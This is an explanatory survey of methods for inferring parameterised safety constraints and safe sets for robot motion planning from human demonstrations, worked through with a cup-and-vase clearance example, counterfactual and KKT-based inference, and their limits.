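# Learning parameterised safety rules and envelopes for motion planning from demonstrations

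## Safety rules with adjustable numbers, and what a planner does with them

Motion planning computes how a robot should move from one place or posture to another. A planner takes a description of the robot, a start, a goal and a list of conditions, and returns an efficient path that meets the conditions. Many of these conditions contain a number. For example, "Stay at least d metres from the vase" is a parameterised safety rule because its wording stays the same from case to case, but someone has to supply the value of d.

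Engineers have mostly chosen these numbers themselves. In *C-LEARN*, a paper on teaching multi-step tasks to a two-armed robot, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah (2017) remarked that experts typically crafted a planner's geometric constraints by hand. The alternative is to record people doing the task and infer the numbers from how they move. Researchers have tried this with robot arms, wheeled robots, quadrotors and simulated cars.

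### The vase example

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a glass vase. The *state* x describes the positions of the arm and the cup at one moment and, for a real arm, also joint angles and speeds. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states together with the motor commands u that produce them, and the *dynamics* f give the next state from the current state and command. The *cost* J is the quantity the planner tries to minimise, such as path length or effort. A *constraint* is a rule that every permitted trajectory must satisfy, written g(x, θ) ≤ 0, where the *parameters* θ are the rule's adjustable numbers. States that satisfy the rule form the *safe set*, and the rest form the *unsafe set*. For the vase, θ is a single number, the *clearance* d, which is the smallest distance the rule allows between cup and vase.

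Finding the best trajectory under a known rule is the *forward problem*:

minimise J(trajectory)

subject to x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), x(0) = start, x(T) = goal, and g(x(t), θ) ≤ 0 at every step t.

A version small enough to solve by hand puts the vase at the origin of a map of the table, the start at (−1, 0) and the goal at (1, 0), with all distances in metres. The planner chooses one waypoint p between them, and the cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two steps:

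J(p) = ‖p − (−1, 0)‖² + ‖(1, 0) − p‖² = 2 + 2‖p‖²

Here ‖p‖ is the waypoint's distance from the vase. Without a rule, the lowest-cost waypoint is (0, 0), with a cost of 2, and the cup goes through the vase. With the rule g(p, d) = d² − ‖p‖² ≤ 0, the lowest-cost permitted waypoints lie on the circle of radius d and have a cost of 2 + 2d², which is 2.18 for d = 0.30.

The rule in this example checks only the waypoint and ignores the lines on either side of it, so a cup that travels through (0, 0.30) comes within about 0.287 m of the vase. Planners for real robots reduce this discrepancy by using many closely spaced waypoints. The example is otherwise realistic. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of cost, the summed squared displacements of points that a camera tracks on the objects, and the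 same kind of rule, a minimum distance between a tracked point and the centre of an obstacle. In one of the paper's tests, a seven-jointed arm carries a cup past an obstacle.

The *inverse problem* is to find θ from recorded trajectories. Each recording is called a *demonstration* and is assumed to obey the unknown rule and be roughly efficient. Suppose a person moves the cup by way of (0, 0.30). Because the demonstration is safe, d can be at most 0.30, but safety alone doesn't rule out d = 0. Efficiency gives a lower bound, because if d were 0.10, the person would probably have gone by way of (0, 0.10), at a cost of only 2.02.

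### Why a constraint and not a penalty

An engineer could also drop the rule from the list of conditions and add a term to the cost that makes closeness to the vase expensive. Learning would then mean learning the weight of that term. Take the simplest version, which adds the rule's own function with a fixed weight c:

J(p) + c(d² − ‖p‖²) = 2 + cd² + (2 − c)‖p‖²

If c is below 2, the lowest-cost waypoint is at the vase itself. If c is above 2, the cost keeps falling without limit as the cup moves away. If c is exactly 2, every waypoint on the table has the same cost. Therefore, no value of c makes 0.30 the unique lowest-cost choice.

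Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove that the same failure occurs in another small problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a set level. They write about training neural networks, but the diagnosis also holds for planners. A penalty weight sets how much task performance to give up for a given improvement on the requirement, but it does not specify what level the requirement demands.

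A more careful penalty, c·max(0, d² − ‖p‖²), applies only to violations. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such classical methods from their criticism, and for the vase any weight above 2 puts the waypoint back on the circle of radius d. But this threshold depends on the rest of the cost. If c = 3 and the movement cost doubles to 4 + 4‖p‖² because the job has become urgent, the weight must now exceed 4, and the lowest-cost waypoint is at the vase again. The constraint keeps the clearance at 0.30 regardless of the movement cost.

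The other argument for constraints is that they can be reused across tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A clearance can be reused in the same way. If the goal moves to (1, 0.40), the cost pulls the waypoint towards (0, 0.20), halfway between start and goal, but the old value d = 0.30 stops it at (0, 0.30) without any new demonstrations. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a constraint learned around four cups kept a physical robot clear of them after the experimenters shifted its starts and goals. The method, *positive-unlabeled* learning, trains on safe examples plus unlabelled ones.

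Penalties transfer between tasks less well than constraints do. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, point out that when a constraint is expressed as a penalty, an observer cannot easily tell whether the demonstrator swerved to avoid the penalty or because swerving helped with the task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove the stronger result that two tasks can share the same constraints even though no single penalty function makes the best permitted behaviour optimal in both. Their proof concerns constraints on expected totals over time, where the best policy may have to randomise, so it does not apply directly to a rule that must hold at every instant. Kim and colleagues also avoid the problem by scaling the learned constraint differently for each task, but then only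 the constraint carries over, and the weight has to be found again for each new task.

Qiu and colleagues tested hard constraints against a method that learns only a soft objective from the same recordings. In 1,000 simulated trials with the cup-carrying arm, both methods always reached the goal. Plans with hard constraints avoided the obstacle in every trial, while plans from the soft method avoided it in 2.1%. The soft objective may not explain the whole difference, because that method also had a less accurate model of the dynamics, with about nine times the prediction error. In a rope task, the soft method had the more accurate model and the difference in obstacle safety was much smaller, 82% against 92%, but the soft method never brought the rope to its goal.

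### Do people keep a fixed distance?

All of this assumes that there is a fixed clearance to find, but much of the research on human movement suggests that people trade distance against effort and risk. In an experiment from *The influence of object identity on obstacle avoidance reaching behaviour* (2014), participants reached as quickly as they could past a glass 8 cm to one side of the midline. When a collision was likely, their hands veered further from a glass full of water than from an empty one of the same shape.

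*Keeping Safe* (Kangur, Billino and Hesse, 2017) found a different response to danger. Its 28 participants took much the same path past a fragile martini glass as past a sturdy lager glass, but their movements took about 15 milliseconds longer with the martini glass. The martini glass tapers towards its stem, so an unchanged path left more room around it. People also differed strongly in how far they shifted their hands to avoid an obstacle, so a robot trained on one person's recordings learns that person's level of caution.

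*Why does an obstacle just below the digits' paths not influence a grasping movement …* (Verheij, Brenner and Smeets, 2013) cites a proposal by the movement scientist James Tresilian that people keep a "minimum preferred distance" from obstacles, which grows with speed and depends on how serious they think a collision would be. The proposal has exceptions. In an earlier experiment by the same group, fingers passed about 1 cm above a tabletop without rising to avoid it, whereas objects beside a target affect the grasp from several centimetres away.

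*An integrative computational approach for obstacle avoidance during action selection* (Zhong, Pouratian and colleagues, 2026) models reaching without a fixed clearance. The model mixes a movement towards the target with a movement away from the obstacle, and adjusts the mix as effort and the probability of collision change. It reproduces some human habits, such as starting out towards an obstacle and then curving round it. The comparison with people is qualitative so far, and the team has not shown that the model predicts human paths better than competing models do.

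In the vase example, it takes recordings of more than one task to tell whether a person follows the rule. A person who follows no rule might instead minimise 2 + 2‖p‖² + 0.0162/‖p‖², where the last term represents a risk that decreases with distance. The minimum is at exactly 0.30 m, so this person can produce the same demonstration as someone who obeys the rule. With the goal at (1, 0.40), however, the rule gives the waypoint (0, 0.30), while the graded risk gives about (0, 0.37).

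Where the margin is a preference, Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better tool. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend constraints because a simple objective plus a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more compactly than one elaborate objective. A constraint can also be useful in practice, since the owner of the vase may want a firm limit whatever the demonstrator intended. In that case, though, the learned number only summarises how one person treated one kind of object at one range of speeds, and an engineer should hesitate to apply it to a fuller glass or a faster arm.

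### Too small or too large

A fitted clearance can be too large or too small. Suppose the true value is 0.30 m and the estimate is 0.20 m. The permitted waypoint that best meets the planner's objective lies on the boundary of the rule, so the planner sends the cup past the vase at 0.20 m, which is 10 cm too close. If the arm also drifts 2 cm from its planned path, the cup may pass at 0.18 m. For this reason, the planner's working region is usually narrower than the estimated safe set. The *safety envelope* consists of the states or actions that remain available once the rule, its margins and the robot's dynamics are applied. If the clearance is too small, the envelope is too large, and the robot can break the vase.

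Too large a clearance can leave the planner with no path. If shelves confine the waypoint to within 0.40 m of the vase, an estimated clearance of 0.50 m rules out every available position, although the true rule allows many of them. In open space the same estimate only causes a detour, which raises the objective the planner minimises from 2.18 to 2.50.

The problem grows with the number of objects. The cautious policy of satisfying every constraint that the recordings have not excluded is impossible in most realistic settings, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020). In a cluttered home, for example, no plan comes with a guarantee unless the demonstrations bring each of the many constraints into play. Kim and colleagues describe an extreme form of the error, in which the learned constraint forbids everything the demonstrator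 did not do. They address this by learning from several tasks at once, so that the recordings cover more of the space.

An oversized clearance is also easier to notice than an undersized one. If it leaves no path, the planner reports a failure and a person can step in. A plan made with an undersized clearance looks ordinary, so the error may go undetected until something breaks.

### From recording to enforcement

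The work has four steps: recording demonstrations, choosing the form of the rule, fitting its numbers, and enforcing the result. In Qiu and colleagues' system, depth cameras record the demonstrations, and the designers choose rules about distance and orientation. The system fits the numbers using the KKT conditions, which are equations and inequalities that efficient constrained motion satisfies. Fitting took 3.7 seconds for the simulated arm. The planner then treats the fitted rules as hard limits, with an extra margin for errors in its predictions. A safety filter outside the planner can also enforce such rules by replacing unsafe actions just before the robot carries them out.

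Later steps cannot correct a poorly chosen form. If the vase has a long handle on one side, a circular rule must either leave the handle exposed or waste space everywhere else, however accurately it is fitted.

This approach grew out of two older lines of research. In the first, inverse optimal control and the related field of inverse reinforcement learning, researchers usually look for the cost function that would make recorded behaviour optimal. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, note that most work on inverse optimisation concerns objectives, and that constraints have drawn attention only recently. In the second, roboticists learned the geometry of particular tasks. Li and Berenson, in *Learning Object Orientation Constraints and Guiding Constraints for Narrow Passages*, extracted limits on an object's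 orientation from a single human demonstration. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah learned relations such as parallel axes, and Subramani, Zinn and Gleicher (2018), in *Inferring geometric constraints in human demonstrations*, fitted models of hinges, slides and planar motion to recorded positions and forces. The 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning an unknown unsafe set shared across tasks with known costs, and represented that set as a grid of cells. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, replaced the grid with a rule g(k, θ) with open parameters, as in the vase example but with the opposite sign for safety. Both papers rely on the same inference: if a demonstration is safe and has the lowest cost the rules allow, then any lower-cost trajectory that meets the known constraints must violate the unknown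 one.

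## What safe demonstrations reveal about forbidden states

Suppose three recordings show a cup passing the vase, with closest approaches of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.45 m. Like the single recording in the earlier example, they show only that the clearance d is between 0 and 0.30 m. More safe recordings can only reduce the upper limit. Recordings of people breaking the rule would raise the lower limit, but *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) points out that unsafe samples are hard to collect because a robot usually runs inside its safe region.

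Chou and colleagues get the lower limit from the demonstrator's efficiency. Suppose the 0.30 m recording is the earlier example, with a cost of 2.18. A path through (0, 0.25) would have had a cost of 2.125. A person who minimises cost would have taken this path unless the rule forbade it, so d > 0.25. The lower-cost path is a *counterfactual trajectory*, one that the demonstrator could have taken but did not. The same reasoning applies to every waypoint less than 0.30 m from the vase, since they all give a cost below 2.18. The clearance therefore cannot be below 0.30 m, and since the safe demonstration passed at 0.30 m, it must be exactly 0.30 m.

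The other two recordings add nothing if the demonstrator had no reason to move the cup closer. For example, with a start at (−1, 0.45) and a goal at (1, 0.45), the optimal waypoint is (0, 0.45) with or without a rule, so no counterfactual exists. A recording gives a lower limit only if the rule made the demonstrator take a worse path than they could have taken without it.

### From cheaper paths to forbidden cells

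A real trajectory has many states, and a forbidden region can have any shape. The 2018 algorithm therefore divides the map into grid cells and tries to identify the unsafe ones. It needs the demonstrations, the cost function, the robot's dynamics and motor limits, and each task's start and goal.

The first step is to generate counterfactuals by *hit-and-run sampling*. The sampler starts at the demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, and calculates how far it can go that way while the trajectory has a lower cost than the demonstration and meets the known conditions. It then jumps to a random point within that range and repeats. In the vase example, the lower-cost waypoints fill a disc of radius 0.30 m. If the sampler moves down from (0, 0.30), the range ends at (0, −0.30), and the jump might land on (0, 0.10). From there, it can move about 0.28 m to either side.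 Over many jumps, the samples spread evenly over the disc. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, a quadratic equation gives the ends of each range. Otherwise the sampler must search for them, which is slower.

A long counterfactual carries little information. If it has twelve states and the start and goal are safe, it shows only that at least one of the ten states in between is unsafe. When those ten states lie in different cells, this rules out just one in 1,024 of the possible unsafe sets. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short segments and keep the rest of the demonstration fixed. If the sampler changes only one state, that state must be unsafe, which can rule out half of the possible sets. This works for costs that add up step by step, because a lower-cost segment then lowers the total cost of the trajectory.

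The next step is an *integer program*, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each cell i gets a variable Oᵢ, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the solver looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

Σ Oᵢ = 0 over the cells on each demonstration

Σ Oᵢ ≥ 1 over the cells on each counterfactual

Usually many solutions remain, so the algorithm checks which cells are unsafe in all of them. It sets each undecided cell's variable to 0 in turn and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, the cell must be unsafe. The cells found this way form a *conservative estimate* of the unsafe set, one that lies wholly inside the true set, provided that every cell is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe and the recordings are optimal sequences of discrete steps.

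Chou and colleagues measured the value of counterfactuals on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remained after the demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Safe recordings only | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

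The last row has 256 (2⁸) sets because the four paths covered 17 cells and left eight unvisited. Counterfactuals prove that six of the eight are unsafe. The other two remain uncertain because any lower-cost path through one also goes through the other. At least one of the two must be unsafe, which leaves three possibilities that no further demonstration with this cost function can distinguish.

The cells can also represent ranges of a quantity such as slope. In another test, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. The algorithm divided slope values into intervals of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. The same method can learn a clearance by dividing the distance to the vase into intervals.

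### When people are not quite optimal

People seldom follow the lowest-cost path exactly. If a recording's cost c may exceed the minimum by up to a fraction δ, only trajectories with a cost below c/(1 + δ) are certain to break the rule. In the vase example, a 5% allowance lowers the threshold from 2.18 to about 2.076 and the lower limit on d from 0.30 to 0.195 m. A 10% allowance removes the lower limit, because the detour adds only 9% to the cost.

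In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues used a graded version of this allowance. People steered a car round a box and between trees, and the cost was travel time. The algorithm treated any trajectory that cost less than 0.9c as certainly unsafe. Between 0.9c and c, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0, so it was one half at 0.95c. Each cell then received a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

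The recovered map had the largest error of the paper's grid experiments. The formal guarantee was also very weak, because it only placed the learned cells within about 10 length units of the true unsafe region, and the whole scene was roughly that size. The inference can use human recordings, but this test gives little support for treating the resulting map as a strict safety limit.

### Why only a thin shell can be proved unsafe

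Even perfect demonstrations cannot prove most states in a large forbidden region unsafe. Chou and colleagues show that if the state moves at most Δx in one time step, the grid method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the region's edge. The method can attribute a violation to one state only if every other state on the counterfactual trajectory is safe, including those just before and after it, so the unsafe state must be within one time step of a safe one.

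Suppose a cup moves past the vase at 0.5 m/s and a camera records it ten times a second. Each step is 5 cm long, so only the ring between 0.25 and 0.30 m from the vase can be proved unsafe. At a hundred frames a second, the ring is 5 mm wide. This limit didn't affect the earlier calculation only because its two steps were each more than a metre long.

A complete ring would still protect the vase, since a trajectory that starts outside cannot enter the region without at least one state in the ring. In practice, the ring has gaps. When the cost is path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the method can prove few cells unsafe along the long straight edges of a region. Restrictive dynamics also cause gaps, because a robot with only one way to get from start to goal has no alternative trajectory to compare with the demonstration. In the experiments, the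 cells proved unsafe tended to cover much less than the true unsafe set.

### Assuming a shape

In their 2019 method, Chou and colleagues get past the shell by assuming a form for the rule and solving for its parameters. With g(x, θ) ≤ 0 meaning safe, the solver looks for a θ such that:

g(x, θ) ≤ 0 for every state x on every demonstration

g(x, θ) > 0 for at least one state x on every counterfactual

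If the forbidden region is a disc centred on the vase, an unsafe state at 0.29 m proves that everything closer is unsafe, and a safe state at 0.30 m proves that everything farther away is safe, including parts of the table that no recording visited. Only the centimetre between these distances remains undecided. Neither inference is possible with the grid method, because its cells are independent.

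For more complicated shapes, the solver can test one point at a time. A point is unsafe if no θ fits the data when the point is constrained to be safe, and safe if no θ fits when it is constrained to be unsafe. If both tests find a θ that fits, the data are not enough to classify the point. When the assumed form is correct and the recordings are optimal sequences of discrete steps, the learned safe and unsafe sets are both conservative estimates.

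*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) compared the two methods on a larger U-shaped region. Under the assumption that the region was a union of three boxes, six of the original eleven demonstrations were enough to recover it exactly.

These conclusions depend on the assumed shape. If the table holds two vases but the rule allows for only one forbidden disc, and every recording passes near the first vase, a single disc fits the data and the method labels the second vase's position as safe. Chou and colleagues prove that their guarantees fail when the assumed form has too few pieces. Assuming too many is safe, although the method may then certify only small regions. The data alone cannot establish how many pieces are enough, because the demonstrations may never come near some of them. When the team let the algorithm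 add boxes only as the data required, it used two boxes for the U after the second demonstration and wrongly marked some safe space as unsafe until it added a third.

The method's main tests used systems that are too complex for a grid:

- **Robot arm.** A simulated seven-jointed arm had to keep its hand within limits on position and tilt, as it might when carrying a cup to a person. Seven computer-generated demonstrations recovered the safe limits almost exactly. The team then recorded five demonstrations from a person moving the arm in virtual reality, and counted only trajectories below 0.9 of the recorded cost as unsafe. The result was close, but the method overestimated the unsafe set in one rotation angle until the fifth demonstration corrected it.
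- **Quadrotor.** Two computer-generated demonstrations were enough to recover limits on a simulated quadrotor's three rotation speeds exactly. The full state had twelve dimensions.
- **Pushing.** A simulated arm pushed a block round a forbidden rectangle. The team had no equations for the block's motion, so they generated counterfactuals by running the simulator, which took two hours per demonstration. With two demonstrations, every state that the method classified as safe or unsafe was classified correctly.

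In all three tests, the true rule was a box, as the method assumed, and the team chose demonstrations that ran up against the limits. On the U-shaped region, they also tried 35 randomly chosen pairs of start and goal. The method still learned the constraint but needed more demonstrations, because many of the paths never touched the forbidden region. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this inefficiency by choosing which demonstrations to request.

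### Would the demonstrator have taken the cheaper path?

*DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns spoken or written instructions into robot control, still uses the counterfactual step. It simulates random inputs and treats the resulting paths that score better than the demonstration on the task objective as violations, assuming the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen them. But a person may have other reasons for passing up a better-scoring path.

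One reason is the equipment, which can limit demonstrators to fewer actions than the robot can perform. *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. In a test with a physical arm, demonstrators used a joystick that moved one axis at a time. A robot trained to copy the recordings took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while the paper's method took 12 seconds. That method learns from the recordings how close each state is to the goal, then lets the robot look for faster ways to get there.

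Counterfactual inference can produce a false safety rule from such a limit. For example, a person using the joystick might move a cup across an empty table from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through the corner (1, 0), at a squared-distance cost of 2. The robot could go diagonally through (0.5, 0.5), at a cost of 1. If the algorithm assumes that the person could have done the same, it marks (0.5, 0.5) as forbidden, along with every other waypoint within about 0.71 m of it. A planner that used this result would avoid a large empty area.

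A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat a safety rule as a limitation of the controls, because a recording alone doesn't show which of the two restricted the demonstrator. Li and colleagues list hardware safety as one reason a demonstrator's actions may be restricted, and their method is designed to go beyond the restrictions. In a simulated maze, all the trained robot's actions were outside the range available to the demonstrator. If a laboratory had set that range to protect people nearby, the robot's faster behaviour would be dangerous.

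The most direct remedy is to include the interface among the known constraints, so that the sampler draws only paths that the person could have produced. In the joystick example, the path through (0, 1) also has a cost of 2, so no alternative has a lower cost and the algorithm infers nothing. The remedy requires an accurate description of the interface, which Li and colleagues note may not be available.

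Better controls can also reduce the problem. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026) notes that paired-arm systems, in which the robot follows a second arm that the operator moves, record precise demonstrations but need dedicated hardware. The paper's system, GLIDE, converts a person's commands into actions that satisfy the task's constraints before the robot carries them out. However, this conversion would make it harder to infer clearances from the recordings. If the software kept the cup 10 cm from the vase, the recordings would show that margin whatever the person intended.

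A demonstrator may also take a longer path because the shorter one was out of sight. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, model a demonstrator who cannot see through obstacles and replans as new areas come into view. They look for arrangements of obstacles that would explain the recorded path. Given enough samples, their algorithm can establish whether a new path is unsafe or possibly safe. However, they describe it as not entirely tractable, and it covers only a point robot in two dimensions.

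Recordings of several tasks can show that the assumed cost is wrong. The person in the previous section who weighed effort against risk passed through (0, 0.30) on one task and about (0, 0.37) on the other. The algorithm infers d = 0.30 from the first recording. On the second task, a path through (0, 0.30) would have had an assumed cost of 2.10, lower than the recorded path's 2.14, so that waypoint must be unsafe if the assumed cost is right. But the first recording passed through it safely, so no value of d fits both recordings, and the solver reports that there is no solution.

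An engineer can easily lose this warning. To cope with imperfect demonstrations, the 2019 method can fit as many counterfactuals as possible and drop the rest. It then returns a clearance even if the demonstrator never followed one, so the number of dropped counterfactuals is worth checking before anyone relies on the result.

In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, a person instead corrects the robot's direction as it moves, and the robot uses the corrections to update its constraint. This method doesn't assume that a whole recorded path was optimal, but it requires someone to watch the robot and intervene.

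Even a person with good controls and a clear view may choose a path that is only *locally optimal*, meaning that no small permitted change would improve it. For example, someone might carry the cup round the longer side of the vase as efficiently as that side allows. The shorter way round is also safe, but counterfactual inference would treat it as a violation. Chou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest using the KKT conditions to learn from such paths.

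## Solving for the clearance from the demonstrator's optimality

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents a method for demonstrations that are only locally optimal. The method solves the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every locally optimal trajectory satisfies if the constraints are well behaved, for the rule's parameters. It does not generate lower-cost paths.

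### The four conditions

Suppose the demonstrator minimises a cost J subject to a rule g(x, θ) ≤ 0 and some known equations h(x) = 0, such as the robot's dynamics. Each constraint has a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number that measures how strongly the constraint affects the solution. The multiplier is λ for the rule and ν for the known equations. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction and steepness of a function's fastest increase. The conditions are:

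- *Primal feasibility:* g(x, θ) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0
- *Dual feasibility:* λ ≥ 0
- *Complementary slackness:* λ · g(x, θ) = 0
- *Stationarity:* ∇J + λ∇g + ν∇h = 0

A ball that has rolled down a slope and come to rest against a wall obeys similar conditions. The ball is not inside the wall (primal feasibility). The wall can push the ball but not pull it (dual feasibility), and it exerts no force unless the ball touches it (complementary slackness). Since the ball is at rest, the forces on it cancel (stationarity).

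### Solving the vase example

In the vase example, J = 2 + 2‖p‖² and g = d² − ‖p‖². Their gradients are 4p and −2p. At the recorded waypoint (0, 0.30), only the y-direction matters, and stationarity gives:

4y − 2λy = 0, so λ = 2

Because λ is positive, complementary slackness requires g = 0. Therefore d² = 0.09, and the clearance is 0.30 m. The counterfactual method gives the same clearance, but this method takes one derivative instead of a search through all the waypoints with a lower objective value.

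The multiplier λ is the rate at which the lowest permitted cost, 2 + 2d², rises with d². This rate is 2, the same as the threshold in the earlier discussion of penalties. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) restates the general result that if the penalty weight is at least as large as the multiplier, every solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one. Doubling the movement cost doubles the multiplier to 4, which is why a weight of 3 then failed.

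The 0.30 m clearance applies only at the waypoint. Between waypoints the cup comes within about 0.287 m, so a planner that enforced 0.30 m at closely spaced points would reject the demonstration that this value was learned from. The learner and the planner should therefore check paths at a similar spacing.

Now suppose the start and goal are at (−1, 0.10) and (1, 0.10), and the waypoint can only move along the line x = 0. The cost is 2 + 2(y − 0.10)². A demonstrator who takes the longer side passes through (0, −0.30) at a cost of 2.32, although passing through (0, 0.30) would cost 2.08. Counterfactual inference would wrongly mark (0, 0.30) as unsafe. Stationarity at the recorded waypoint gives 4(−0.40) + 0.60λ = 0, so λ is about 2.67 and d is again 0.30 m.

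As with counterfactuals, a path that the rule did not affect gives no lower limit on the clearance d. In the earlier example with the start and goal at a height of 0.45 m, the cost gradient at the waypoint is zero, so λ = 0, and d can be anything from 0 to 0.45 m.

### From equations to a solver

The *inverse KKT problem* is to find values of θ, λ and ν that satisfy the KKT conditions for the recorded trajectories. All demonstrations share the same θ, but each has its own multipliers because the rule may have affected one path and not another.

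Complementary slackness is awkward for a solver because it multiplies two unknowns, λ and a function of θ. Chou and colleagues replace the product with two switches, z₁ and z₂, which must each be 0 or 1:

λ ≤ M · z₁

−g(x, θ) ≤ M · z₂

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1

Here M is a large constant, and engineers call this a *big-M formulation*. If z₁ is 0, then λ must be 0, and if z₂ is 0, then g must be 0, because primal feasibility already keeps g from being positive. z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 1, so at least one of λ and g must be 0. In the vase example, stationarity requires λ = 2, so z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and d² = 0.09. M must be large enough to allow the true solution. With M = 1, λ could not reach 2, and the solver would wrongly report that no clearance fits.

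The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which every condition is linear and some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers can find a solution or prove that none exists.

Forbidden boxes need more switches. A state is outside a box if it lies beyond at least one face, so the solver has to choose one such face for each state. Only a face that the path touches can contribute to stationarity. If the parameters only slide the faces in or out, the linear form is exact and the solver returns θ itself.

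The problem is harder if the parameters also change the direction of the rule's gradient. For example, if the vase's position q is unknown, the gradient becomes −2(p − q), and the stationarity condition contains the product λq. A product of two continuous unknowns has no exact linear form, so Chou and colleagues replace λq with a free variable wherever the path touches the boundary. With this replacement, the solver can no longer recover θ, but it can still test whether particular states are safe.

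When the shape of the unsafe set is unknown, the method builds it from boxes, starting with one and adding another whenever no parameters satisfy the conditions for all the demonstrations. Suppose one path bends round the vase, another bends round a laptop, and a third passes safely between them. A single box that touched the first two paths would cover part of the third, so the solver finds no solution and the method adds a second box.

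In 2019, Chou and colleagues used counterfactuals to test this kind of growth in the number of boxes on a diagonal I-shaped region, which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly. The algorithm needed three boxes to fit the first demonstration, five after the second, and six after the third and fourth. The earlier warning about assuming too few boxes still applies.

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, represent g with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function, so they don't have to choose a shape for the boundary. Wherever a path touches the boundary, g is zero and the KKT conditions give an estimate of the gradient of g. The Gaussian process estimates the rest of the boundary from these points. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*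 uses the same representation to find where the boundary is most uncertain.

### States that are safe whatever the parameter

Often more than one θ satisfies the conditions. Let F be the set of all such θ. The *guaranteed safe set* contains the states that are safe under every θ in F, and the *guaranteed unsafe set* contains those that are unsafe under every θ in F. The solver tests a state as in the 2019 method, but uses the KKT conditions instead of counterfactuals.

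After the recording at 0.45 m, F contains every clearance from 0 to 0.45 m. A state 0.50 m from the vase is guaranteed safe, but the answer for a state at 0.20 m is "unsure". The recording at 0.30 m reduces F to a single value, and the state at 0.20 m becomes guaranteed unsafe.

A planner can run a query for each state it considers, or it can extract whole safe regions in advance. To extract a region, the solver finds the largest box around a chosen point that lies inside the guaranteed safe set. Around (0, 0.50), with d = 0.30, this box is a square with sides of 0.40 m. The planner then only has to check that its path stays inside such boxes, which is much faster than querying each state. If no path stays inside the boxes, the planner can look for one that avoids the guaranteed unsafe set, but that path is not guaranteed to be safe.

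Chou and colleagues prove that both sets are conservative estimates if the rule has the assumed form and the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal. The demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions under the true parameter θ*, so θ* belongs to F. A state in the guaranteed safe set is safe under every member of F, including θ*, and is therefore truly safe. The same argument works for unsafe states. It also covers the version with free variables, because the looser conditions can only add parameters to F, so the guaranteed sets may be smaller but are still correct.

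### Imperfect demonstrations

Suppose a person repeats the vase task and passes at 0.30 m and then at 0.34 m. Each recording requires λ = 2, so the clearance d must equal the passing distance in that recording, and no single d satisfies both.

Rickenbach and colleagues describe a similar problem in learning costs under known constraints. When measurements contain random noise, a recorded state has zero probability of lying exactly on a constraint boundary. Strict complementary slackness then sets every multiplier to zero, so the learner treats the demonstrator as unconstrained. Their method replaces the constraints with penalties and smooths the switch between touching and not touching a boundary. In simulations of three systems, it outperformed the usual relaxation when the demonstrations were noisy.

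Chou and colleagues relax stationarity and complementary slackness by minimising their total violation, or *residual*. They still require that λ ≥ 0 and that every recorded state obey the rule. Papadimitriou and Li relax and enforce the same conditions for linear systems.

For the two recordings, this gives d = 0.30 m, and the second recording leaves a residual of 2(0.34² − 0.30²), or about 0.051. For repeated recordings of this task, the relaxed method always returns the distance of the closest one. If the true clearance is 0.30 m but a careless person never comes closer than 0.34 m, a single recording at 0.34 m gives 0.34 m with no residual, so a small residual does not prove that the estimate is right. If a camera error places one waypoint at 0.27 m, the method returns 0.27 m, which is too small and could be dangerous.

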